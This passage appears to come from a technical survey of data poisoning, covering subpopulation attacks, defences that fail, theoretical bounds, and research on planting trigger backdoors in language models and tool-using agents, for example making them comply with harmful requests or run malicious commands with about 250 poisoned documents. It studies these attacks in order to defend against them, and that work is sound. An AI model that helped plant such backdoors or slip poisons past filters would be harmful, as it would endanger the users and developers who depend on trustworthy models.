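The attacker either chose a group by recorded attributes, such as a combination of race, gender and education, or trained its own model and divided the examples into 100 clusters using the features from the model's last layer. It then drew examples of the chosen group from its own dataset, gave them all the same wrong label and added them to the training set. The number of added examples was half, one or two times the number of group members in the training data.

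The table shows results for clusters. Damage is the accuracy, in percentage points, that the model lost on unseen members of a group, averaged over the five worst-hit groups. The last column gives the accuracy lost on everyone else when there was one poison per group member.

| Dataset | Average group size | Damage, 0.5 poisons per member | Damage, 1 per member | Damage, 2 per member | Loss elsewhere |
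|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 181 | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | 38 | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| Census records (Adult) | 45 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 136 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |

On CIFAR-10, with 25,000 clean training images, one poison per member is about 0.7 percent of the data. Accuracy over all images fell by less than 2 points, a drop the model's owner could easily attribute to chance.

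These are the worst cases, identified by measuring the damage afterwards, so the damage to a typical cluster was smaller. Groups defined by recorded attributes were also harder to attack. In the census data, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4 to 76.7 percent with two poisons per group member. The attack was also weaker when the attacker knew less about the victim's model. When the attacker made its CIFAR-10 clusters with a different type of network, the damage fell from about 62 points to about 16.

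An attacker who wants to change the predictions on particular images also does better when those images come from one subpopulation. Jagielski and colleagues used the gradient-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues against sets of 30 test images. With 500 poisons, the attack changed the predictions on 13.4 percent of the targets when they came from one cluster and 7.2 percent when they were random images of one class. Similar images share features that the network uses, so a poison that changes the prediction on one tends to change the predictions on the others.

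### Defences against subpopulation attacks

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM and Sever, and gave both defences the exact number of poisons. The table shows the damage to four face groups at two poisons per group member.

| Group | No defence | TRIM | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

The defences helped in most of these cases. On average, TRIM reduced the damage from 33 to 12 points and Sever reduced it to about 18. But the owner of a dataset cannot tell in advance which group they won't help, and an attacker can choose among many groups. Each group has so few members that a handful of predictions can change its figure by several points. On the film reviews, TRIM didn't reduce the damage for a model with only its last layers retrained, and reduced it by about 8 percent for a fully retrained one.

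TRIM can also make matters worse, as the search for a trimmed fit did in the earlier regression example. In a small artificial dataset with three groups of 20 points, 30 mislabelled points in one group made TRIM delete genuine points instead of the poisoned ones.

The defences that search for clusters in a network's features did little. Activation clustering found all the poisons in a face group but deleted 25.7 percent of the training data with them, and the damage fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points. On the film reviews, spectral signatures deleted 15 percent of the data and found 13.3 percent of the poisons, slightly worse than deleting reviews at random. These poisons have no trigger, so they share no unusual component to distinguish them from the genuine members of the group.

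### An impossibility result and its assumptions

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners cannot resist these attacks. Their theorem assumes that the data consist of k separate groups, that there are two possible labels, and that the learner gives each group the single label that makes the fewest mistakes on that group's training examples. For any dataset of n examples, an attacker can then change the prediction for some group with probability at least one half by adding at most n/k poisons. The attacker copies the smallest group, which has at most n/k members, and reverses the labels of the copies.

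The bound n/k can greatly overstate the number of poisons an attack needs. With 1,000 examples in five groups, the bound is 200. But if the smallest group makes up 1 percent of the population, 20 poisons are enough with a probability of 99.3 percent.

The critical assumption is that the learner treats each group separately. This holds for methods such as nearest neighbours, which predict from the most similar training examples. It does not hold for a linear classifier, because the same few parameters must fit all groups. If data from the other groups already indicates the right label for the victims, the attacker has to outweigh that evidence as well. Neural networks seem to lie in between. Even with two poisons per member, no group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy.

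The theorem also covers only defences that work from the data without human help. A trusted set of examples with carefully checked labels would reveal the attack on the hospital data, since the model would fail on every patient in the set who has the condition. But the set has to contain enough of these patients, so its owner must know which groups to include.

### Why some groups are easier to attack

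Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) measured how many poisoned training points an attacker needs to make a linear classifier misclassify half of a group, in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*. They used stronger attacks than adding mislabelled copies, and targeted over 12,000 groups in artificial two-dimensional datasets and 2,736 groups in the census data.

When the two classes overlapped, nearly all groups were easy targets. In one such dataset, attacking the most resistant of the four groups shown took poisons equal to 3.5 percent of the training set. When the classes were well separated, the amount of poison needed varied much more. In one dataset of this kind, it ranged from just over 5 percent to just under 36 percent of the training set.

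The group's size, the model's accuracy on it and the model's loss on it did not predict how hard it was to attack. The best predictor was the difference in clean-data loss between the ordinary model and a model that misclassifies at least half of the group but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible. If the difference is small, the classifier can misclassify the group without hurting its other predictions, so the group is easier to attack. A group surrounded by similar examples with the same label is hard to attack, because the decision boundary cannot move past it without misclassifying its neighbours.

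This finding follows partly from the method, because the attack steers the classifier towards a chosen bad model and needs fewer poisons when that model fits the clean data well. Defenders who have clean data to measure can still use the finding to rank groups by risk. Descriptions in ordinary words are less useful for ranking them. Among women in clerical jobs, misclassifying half of those recorded as "not in family" took poisons equal to 7 percent of the training set, while 2 percent was enough for those recorded as "unmarried".

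### Influence on the parameters and on one prediction

The same gap appears in the influence curve. An example's influence on one prediction is its influence on the parameters, −H⁻¹∇L, multiplied by the gradient of that prediction with respect to the parameters. The bound on the prediction is therefore the bound on the parameters times the length of this gradient, which can be large.

In the simplest case, a model stores one average per group. If a group makes up a share p of n records and the labels are 0 or 1, adding one record can move the group's average by about 1/(pn), but it moves the average prediction over all inputs by only about 1/n. For the patients in the hospital example, p is 0.01, so a record can move the group's prediction a hundred times as much as the overall average. The 1,010 poisons lower the group's average from 1 to 0.498 and the overall average by about 0.005.

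In high dimensions, an attacker can exploit this gap even against a covariance filter that meets its guarantee. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 measurements, each with a variance of 1, and the two classes are centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 3. The classifier estimates μ by taking a robust mean of each input multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. It scores a new input by its dot product with the estimate and reports the sign. If the estimate is exact, an input from the positive class scores 9 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so the clean error is 0.13 percent.

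An attacker who controls 1 percent of the data wants the classifier to reject one particular positive input. The attacker places the poisoned points 10 units from the mean, in the direction opposite to that input. The variance in this direction rises to 1.98, which a filter may tolerate, and the estimate moves by 0.1, as in the earlier filter example. The target is about 100 units long, so its score falls by 0.1 × 100 = 10. This is enough to reject any target with an original score below 10, which includes 63 percent of the positive class. The scores of other inputs typically change by about 0.1, and the average error stays at 0.13 percent. The attack succeeds even though the filter keeps the estimate within the bound in its theorem.

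### What a budget buys in theory

Learning theorists have studied an attacker who sees the test input before choosing the poisons. The results depend heavily on what the attacker may add and on the assumptions about the learner.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, derives poisoning attacks from concentration of measure, a fact about large random samples. In a random sample of n records, any quantity that changes by at most 1 when one record changes will usually stay within a few multiples of √n of its average.

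To apply this, call a training set bad if a given learner misclassifies a given test input after training on it, and suppose that 1 percent of honest training sets are bad. The number of records an attacker must replace to make a training set bad changes by at most 1 when one record changes, so it stays close to its average. That number is zero for 1 percent of training sets, so the average cannot be far above zero. With 100,000 records, the average is at most 480, and the number is at most 960 for 99 percent of training sets. An attacker who replaces less than 1 percent of the records can thus raise the chance of failure on this input from 1 percent to 99 percent.

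The attacker needs to replace a number of records proportional to √n, so the required share shrinks as the dataset grows. With 10 million records, about 0.1 percent is enough. The replacements can all be correctly labelled, because the attacker is aiming for a bad training set that honest sampling could have produced.

The argument proves that a bad training set exists nearby but gives no way to find it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) provides polynomial-time attacks. The larger limitation is the assumption that the learner already fails on this input with some reasonable probability. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, point out that results of this type show that attacks can raise the error on specific inputs but don't establish what share of all inputs is vulnerable.

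*Correct labels, unlimited budget.* *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can add any number of examples, anywhere, as long as every label is correct. Whether the restriction on labels is enough protection depends on the learner. Suppose readings above 0 are positive, and a learner puts its cutoff halfway between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. If these are −0.01 and 0.01, the cutoff is 0. Adding one correctly labelled negative example at −0.0001 moves the cutoff to about 0.005, so the learner now misclassifies a reading of 0.004. If a learner instead puts its cutoff at the lowest positive example, correctly labelled additions can only move the cutoff closer to 0, so they never cause a new mistake.

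Hanneke and colleagues let the attacker replace a share ε of the training set with arbitrary examples. They first assume that some rule in the learner's class of possible rules makes no mistakes on clean data. The lowest error that a learner can guarantee is then of order dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

The factor d comes from the attacker's knowledge of the test input. Suppose there are 20 groups that each make up slightly less than 1 percent of the data, and each can have either label. An attacker with 1 percent of the data who doesn't know the test input has to pick one group and replace its records. An attacker who knows it can replace all the records of whichever group it belongs to. The learner then has to guess the label of any input from the 20 groups, so its error is about 10 percent. In the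 untargeted version, the best guarantee is an error of 2 percent, however large d is.

Hanneke and colleagues reach the optimal rate by voting. The learner divides the training set into about 7εn blocks, trains a separate model on each block and predicts the majority answer. With 100,000 records and 1 percent contamination, that means 7,000 models with about 14 records each. The attacker can change 1,000 records, which affects at most 1,000 models. The vote fails only if at least half the models are wrong, so at least 2,500 of them, or 36 percent, must be wrong even without the attack. The share of inputs for which this happens is at most 2.8 times the models' average error, which is of order d/14. Certified defences use the same kind of vote to count how many changed records a single prediction can withstand.

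More data does not reduce the error if the attacker's share, ε, stays the same. The blocks grow only when ε falls, so a larger dataset just adds voters of the same quality. Hanneke and colleagues build on an earlier result by Gao and colleagues, which shows that targeted poisoning stops being an obstacle to learning when the attacker's share tends to zero as the dataset grows.

The situation is worse when labels are noisy, so that even the best rule makes mistakes. For example, a learner might predict a fair coin toss from 10,000 earlier tosses, while an attacker who knows the result to be predicted may change 1 percent of them. Without an attack, a learner that predicts the majority is wrong half the time. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so the attacker can usually put the majority on the wrong side by changing 100 tosses, and the learner is then wrong 98 percent of the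 time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a similar attack works on every deterministic learner and can force its error to at least about twice that of the best rule.

A learner that makes random choices does much better. If it takes the majority of 101 randomly chosen tosses, the same attack lowers the expected share of heads from 50 to 49 percent, and the learner is wrong about 58 percent of the time.

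*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to every class with a finite VC dimension d. For a class of m rules, the learner picks each rule with a probability proportional to exp(−t × its training error), where t = √(ln m/ε). An attacker who replaces a share ε of the data changes any rule's training error by at most ε, so the probability of picking that rule changes by a factor of at most e^(2tε). A smaller t keeps this factor closer to 1 but makes the learner more likely to choose a poor rule. The chosen t balances these two effects and gives an extra error of order √(ε ln m). For infinite classes, the learner first selects a finite set of representative rules, and the extra error becomes √(dε), up to logarithmic factors.

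Chornomaz and colleagues show that no learner can do better than this rate, even with more data, and that the attacker gains nothing from seeing the learner's random choices in advance. The rate doesn't yet provide usable protection, because their explicit upper bound, 36√(dε) × ln(e/(dε)), exceeds 100 percent unless dε is below about 4 in a million. Their explicit lower bound at d = 1 and 1 percent contamination is only 0.3 percent, so the error an attacker can cause could be anywhere in a wide range.

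| Result | What the attacker may do | Budget | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of measure | replace records with correct ones | on the order of √n records | an occasional failure on one input becomes almost certain |
| Clean-label attack | add correct records anywhere | unlimited | protection depends on how the learner uses correct examples |
| Targeted, some rule is perfect | replace records with anything | a share ε | lowest guaranteed error of order dε |
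| Targeted, no rule is perfect | replace records with anything | a share ε | lowest extra error of order √(dε) with a randomized learner |

### The cost of ignoring rare records

A learner could protect every group by limiting how much any 1,010 records can influence any prediction. But if adding or removing 1,010 records can never change the prediction for a group, the learner learns nothing from a group with 1,010 honest records or fewer, because removing them all would leave the prediction unchanged. It can be right about that group only if the rest of the data implies the answer.

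The voting method has this problem. With 7,000 blocks of about 14 records, 87 percent of the models are trained without any patients who have the rare condition from the hospital example. If those models predict the label that is common among other patients, and that label is "low risk", the vote is wrong for the whole group even without an attack.

Real data often contain a long tail of rare groups, such as photographs from unusual angles, and many of these groups appear only once in the training set. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that a model has to memorize these single examples to achieve the lowest possible error on new data (summarized in *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024).

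Suppose a tenth of all inputs come from 10,000 rare types, and each type has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in any given record. Each type has one of two possible labels. A training set of 100,000 records will contain no examples of about 37 percent of the types, one example of another 37 percent, and two or more of the rest. A learner that memorizes single examples has to guess only for the types it has never seen, which adds 1.8 points to its average error. A learner that needs two examples of a type also has to guess for types it has seen once, which raises the added error to 3.7 points. A learner that needs over a thousand examples has to guess for every type, which adds 5 points.

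The learner that memorizes is the most accurate of the three and the easiest to attack. Two mislabelled records, or 0.002 percent of the data, outvote a type's single genuine example. One is enough if the data has no genuine examples of the type. A backdoor is an extreme case of this, because its trigger creates a kind of input with no clean examples.

Feldman's argument applies to groups whose labels a model cannot work out from other examples. If most rare types resemble common ones, memorization matters less, and limiting each example's influence reduces accuracy less. According to Gupta and colleagues, Feldman and Zhang later found evidence of memorization in real image data, where a network got some rare test images right because of one closely related training image. Geiping and colleagues measured a large loss of accuracy with differentially private training, which also fits the argument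 because that method limits the influence of each example.

### Larger models

Larger models can memorize more, so if memorization exposes rare groups, larger models should be easier to attack. Gupta and colleagues tested this in 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities. The attacker reversed some of the labels on a group's existing records instead of adding new records. In the strongest attack used on all three datasets, two thirds of the group's labels were wrong.

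At this setting, the damage was 89 percent higher for the largest model than for the smallest on the census records, 45 percent higher on the comments and 22 percent higher on the photographs. With half the labels wrong, the differences were 82, 27 and 0 percent, respectively.

Model size mattered most when the targeted group was medium-sized. When the attacker targeted 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists, the smallest language model lost 2 points of accuracy on the group and a larger one lost 82. Attacks on large groups damaged every model about equally, because the poisons made up a substantial part of the dataset.

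The smallest groups suffered little damage, averaging 4 points on the comments and 9 on the photographs. This conflicts with a simple reading of the impossibility theorem, in which the smallest group is the easiest target. The theorem assumes that the learner recognizes each group and labels it separately. A network may never learn that a few dozen people with a certain combination of hair colour, age and skin tone form a group, and then wrong labels on some of them don't carry over to the others. The clusters that Jagielski and colleagues attacked were also small, but they came from a network's own features, so the network already treated their members alike. Small groups that people would recognize are therefore harder to attack than whichever groups the model makes easy to harm.

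## Poison fractions and poison counts in large language models

Robust estimation measures an attack by its share of the data. For a large language model, that share can be tiny even when the attacker plants hundreds of documents. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers use hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) or more, mostly from the public web. A larger corpus dilutes a fixed number of poisoned documents, which makes the model safer if the damage depends on their share. If the damage depends on their number instead, a larger corpus makes poisoning easier, because the attacker needs no more documents and has more places to put them.

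### What the influence curve predicts

Suppose k poisons sit at a point z among N training examples, so that ε = k/N. To first order, the estimate shifts by

(k/N) × IC(z)

Huber's estimator had a gross-error sensitivity of 1.67 in the first worked example, so 250 poisons can shift its estimate by at most about 0.004 in a dataset of 100,000 points and about 0.000004 in one of 100 million. To keep the damage constant, an attacker has to add poisons in proportion to the size of the dataset.

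Earlier research on poisoned pretraining also expressed the amount of poison as a fraction of the corpus, such as 0.1 percent. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1 percent is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, which few attackers could plant.

### Why a trigger escapes dilution

The hospital example included an exception. If a group makes up a share p of the N clean records, k poisons placed in that group are diluted only by its pN clean records. Their effect therefore depends on their share of the group, k/(k + pN).

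For a backdoor, the group is all inputs that contain the trigger. If no clean document contains the trigger, pN is zero and the poisons make up the whole group, however large the corpus is.

The influence formula, −H⁻¹∇L, fails for the same reason. A parameter change that affects only triggered inputs leaves the loss on clean data unchanged, so the Hessian H is zero in that direction and has no inverse. The small factor k/N then multiplies an influence that has no upper limit.

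A toy model shows how the effect of poisoning can depend on the number of poisons rather than their fraction. Suppose a model produces the planted behaviour with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where the score s is −10 on ordinary inputs and −10 + w on inputs with the trigger. Clean data keep the score on ordinary inputs at −10, and w starts at zero. Training takes one small step per example. A clean example contains no trigger, so its gradient with respect to w is zero and it does not change w. Each poison raises w by η/(1 + e^(−10+w)), where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, the results are as follows.

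| Poisons seen | Chance of the planted behaviour on triggered inputs |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 250 | 93% |

The training set size N does not appear in the calculation. The model does not respond to the trigger when there are few poisoned examples, then learns it over a fairly narrow range of counts. Doubling the step size halves the number of poisoned examples needed. Larger models learn more from each example, which has a similar effect, so they could need fewer poisoned examples even though they train on more clean data.

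### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every model size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents three times.

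The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016 percent for one with 13 billion. Models of every size also learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents.

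Contamination of 0.00016 percent is harmless by the standards of robust estimation, because the covariance filter's error bound of σ√ε is then about 0.0013σ, ignoring constants. A defender could easily meet that bound and still deploy a model with a working backdoor.

The experiment places the threshold only between 100 and 250 documents, so it does not show that the required number is exactly constant. A requirement that rose slowly from 110 to 240 over this range of sizes would have produced the same successes and failures.

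### Changing the mixture

Souly and colleagues ran experiments that took less compute to separate the number of poisons from other features of the data. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point, adding poisons to plant a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Poisons made up between 0.1 and 5 percent of the new data. Models that had seen the same number of poisons had similar attack success rates, whatever the percentage.

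Each poison was less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples that the model processes in a single training step. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive steps that include poisons, and that a crowded batch uses up many poisons in one step. They do not expect this to matter in realistic attacks, where poisons would be spread thinly.

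Another test started from three points in Pythia's original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches. Four batches containing only poisons were enough for a strong backdoor at all three points, so the amount of clean data the model had already trained on made no visible difference.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate. For a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisons at all three dataset sizes, which spanned the same range. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by a factor of 16 cut the number of poisons needed from 90 to 20. The toy model also predicts a reduction, but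 a larger one.

Souly and colleagues also fitted equations to these results. In their equation for Llama, the number of poisons needed for a given success rate grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. By that equation, an 80 percent success rate takes about 30 poisons among 1,000 examples and 34 among 100,000. They caution that many other equations would fit as well. Their equation for GPT-3.5 gives 32 to 37 poisons for the same two dataset sizes, well below the 50 to 90 they report from the actual runs.

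### What clean training removes

Clean data matter more when they come after the poisons. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate fell slowly. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisons earlier, even though every backdoor started with a success rate near 100 percent. In the Llama experiments, 100,000 clean examples after the poisons brought the rate close to zero, regardless of how many poisons the model had seen.

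Training against the planted behaviour weakened it faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30 percent, and similar training cut it almost to zero in Pythia. The researchers say they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic training from start to finish.

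Forgetting could bring the fraction back. In the toy model, suppose the poisons are spread evenly and each clean example erases a tiny share δ of w. While the triggered behaviour is still rare, the value of w at the end of training is about

ηk × (1 − e^(−δN)) / (δN)

If the model forgets little over the whole run, δN is small and w is about ηk, which depends only on the poison count k. If it forgets a lot, w is about ηk/(δN), which depends on the fraction k/N. The number of poisons needed would then stay constant only in training runs short enough for the model to retain the effect of its early poisons.

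The Llama results don't fit this formula well. Clean data erased the backdoor when it came after the poisons, but the same amount mixed with the poisons barely raised the number of poisons needed. Forgetting probably doesn't remove a constant share of the backdoor per example. In one of the Pythia runs, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly.

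### Where the count rule holds and where it fails

Other fine-tuning experiments support the count rule. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, a preprint from the company hydrox.ai, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a backdoor meant to make a model comply with unsafe requests. The threshold hardly changed between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples or between models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Above it, models nearly always gave the planted response to the trigger. Some Llama models then produced harmful content, while GPT-3.5 mostly did not.

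The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor differs between behaviours. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor for a harmful action in models that operate software tools. Over 161 training runs, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data, and it took hold often only from about 1,000.

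In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues found the opposite. When they varied the mixture, the attack's effectiveness depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number, and 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones were as effective as 4,000 with 6,000.

The difference probably comes from the trigger. The poisons in that experiment had no trigger and aimed to make a model favour Catholicism in general. Clean examples also affect how the model answers ordinary questions, so they directly counteract the poisons, as other patients' records would in the hospital example. Draganov and colleagues also built a triggered version, but they used a single mixture of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, so it cannot separate the effect of the number of poisons from the effect of their percentage.

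*Phantom Transfer* agrees with other work that larger models are easier to poison. Draganov and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on identical datasets for 30 public figures. The larger the model, the more figures for which the attack raised its preference. How strongly the attack worked for any one figure was hard to predict.

For backdoors whose triggers are rare in clean data, the evidence supports the claim that poisoning depends on the absolute number of poisons rather than the rate, but only over the ranges that researchers have tested. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) presents this as a key finding about poisoning in general, which is too broad.

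### Backdoors in agents

Souly and colleagues planted simple behaviours in their experiments. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a harder one, in which a model that types commands into a computer runs a malicious command when it meets a trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then turned the models into agents through several further stages of clean training. The three model sizes all trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the final agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs.

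| Parameters | Trigger made of ordinary text | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Single attempts succeeded less often, with the largest agent producing the command in 50.9 percent of them with the ordinary trigger and 1.8 percent with the rare one. Hu and colleagues argue that measuring success over 32 attempts is fairer, because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

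Clean fine-tuning did not remove the strongest backdoor. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger worked 92.0 percent of the time after the first stage and 92.7 percent after the last. Poisoned and unpoisoned models scored almost the same on standard tests after pretraining, with 58.5 and 58.3 percent at the largest size. These results are less reassuring than the backdoor decay that Souly and colleagues measured, though the behaviours, triggers and later training all differed.

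Hu and colleagues then lowered the poisoning rate for the largest model, using the rare trigger and a single training run at each rate.

| Share of tokens poisoned | Success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 1.4% |

The 0.1 percent result comes from the most successful of three runs at that rate, whose success rates ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 percent, so the drop is less steep than it looks. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between 0.8 and 1.4 percent, about six prompts out of 1,000, to noise. Still, the backdoor almost never worked at the lowest rate, even though that rate corresponds to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

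Comparing document counts exaggerates the gap, because these documents were much shorter. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. Similar amounts of poisoned text produced a reliable backdoor for gibberish but a very weak one for an action that had to survive several further stages of training.

The study's results do not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their fraction of the corpus matters, because the corpus always had 100 billion tokens and lowering the poisoning rate lowered both. A test would need to keep the number of poisoned documents fixed while changing the amount of clean text.

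### Damage to average performance

An attacker who wants to make the whole model worse has to compete with all the clean data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage by training pairs of language models, one on poisoned data and one on clean data, and comparing their perplexity on clean text. At poisoning rate ε, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly Cεᵃ, where the exponent a was usually not a whole number. Both C and a changed with model size and training length.

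Fractional exponents were a surprise, because smooth training objectives should give a square law. Halder and colleagues prove this in two steps. If the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at a proper minimum, poisoning shifts the parameters by

−εH⁻¹g

plus smaller terms, where g is the difference between the average gradients of the poisoned and clean data. This is the influence curve again. At a minimum the clean loss is flat, so a small shift in any direction raises it only in proportion to the square of the shift. The damage is therefore proportional to ε². Cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth.

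The proof requires that the clean data constrain every change in the parameters, so it doesn't apply to parameter changes in the direction of a trigger. Even where it applies, it shows only that a small attack has little effect on average performance. At the poisoning rate ε of 0.00016 percent, ε² is less than three in a trillion.

To explain the fractional exponents, Halder and colleagues look at data with heavy tails, in which extreme values are fairly common and carry useful information. Suppose the share of clean values above u falls as u^(−q), so that a smaller q means a heavier tail, and the learner cuts every value above τ down to τ. Two errors then pull in opposite directions:

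- Cutting loses information from the clean tail, which causes an error of about τ^(−(q−1)).
- Poisons can still reach τ, which causes an error of about ετ.

Raising τ reduces the first error and increases the second. The two balance when τ is about ε^(−1/q), which makes the total error about ε^(1−1/q). The added loss scales with the square of the error, or ε^(2−2/q). When q = 2, the total error is about √ε, the same √ε that limited the covariance filter, and for the same reason. With 1 percent poison, the best τ is then about 10 and each error is about 0.1.

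Halder and colleagues also solve a model in which each example carries information about only one of many coordinates. If every coordinate has many clean examples, poisoned examples are a small minority on each, and the exponent is 2 − 2/q. If each coordinate has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned example can dominate its coordinate. The rate ε then determines how many coordinates the attacker damages, but not how badly, and the exponent falls to q/(q+2).

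| Conditions | Exponent | Added loss at 1% poison | Added loss at 0.01% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth objective | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Heavy tail (q = 4), many examples per coordinate | 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Heavy tail (q = 2), many examples per coordinate | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Heavy tail (q = 2), few examples per coordinate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

These values leave out constants, so only the comparison between the last two columns is meaningful. The bottom row most closely resembles a trigger, because in both cases the clean data contain almost no evidence to counter the poisons. Even in that row, the damage shrinks as ε falls, because average loss depends on how many coordinates the poisons reach, whereas a backdoor attacker needs to reach only one.

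The mathematics is exact for the simplified model, but extending it to language models requires assumptions about training that Halder and colleagues say remain to be established. Their experiments also used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do, so the fitted power law may not hold at the lower rates relevant to backdoors.

### How much a filter has to catch

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, a filter must bring that number below a fixed threshold. Suppose 100 documents are too few for a backdoor, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. To leave only 100, a filter must remove 60 percent of 250 poisoned documents, 96 percent of 2,500, or 99.6 percent of 25,000. Removing 90 percent of 2,500 would leave 250, which is enough for the backdoor.

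The filter also has to find a few poisons among many clean documents. A corpus of 260 billion tokens contains about 155 million documents of 1,680 tokens. If a filter catches 150 of the 250 poisons and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean documents, it flags about 1.55 million documents, and roughly one in 10,000 of those is a poison. People could not check them all, so the developer would have to delete them unread. The feature-space detectors described earlier were tested on data where poisons were hundreds of times more common, at 0.1 percent of the images or more.

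Random deletion leaves the poisons' share of the corpus unchanged but reduces their number, so it becomes useful if an attack's success depends on the count. Training on a random 40 percent of the corpus would cut 250 poisons to about 100. This discards most of the data, but certified defences use the same effect by training many models, each on n of the N examples, and tolerate on the order of N/n poisons.

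The threshold of 100 comes from one behaviour, and a filter designer wouldn't know the attacker's aim. Up to 750 surviving examples would have been harmless for the agent backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues planted by fine-tuning in their experiments, but 100 would have been too many for the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5.

### Access to web corpora

These calculations matter only if attackers can get documents into training corpora. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that they can. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's group estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens. That is about 8 billion tokens, or nearly five million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an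 estimate that poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60.

Victoria Graf and colleagues studied whether poisoned text survives the processing that turns raw web pages into training data. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, they reported in July 2026 that such content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages before training, so a page that an attacker controls may not get through. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both inserted their poisons directly into the training data, so their results cover only what happens after the poisons get in.

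An attacker on the open web also can't choose when poisoned documents appear in a model's training, or keep developers from training on clean data afterwards. But a larger corpus draws on more sources, and each new source is another place to plant a document.

### Small models and simple behaviours

The largest model in these pretraining experiments has 13 billion parameters, and the largest in the agent study has 4 billion. Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger and expect them to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size in every configuration they tested. They could not afford the training runs to check.

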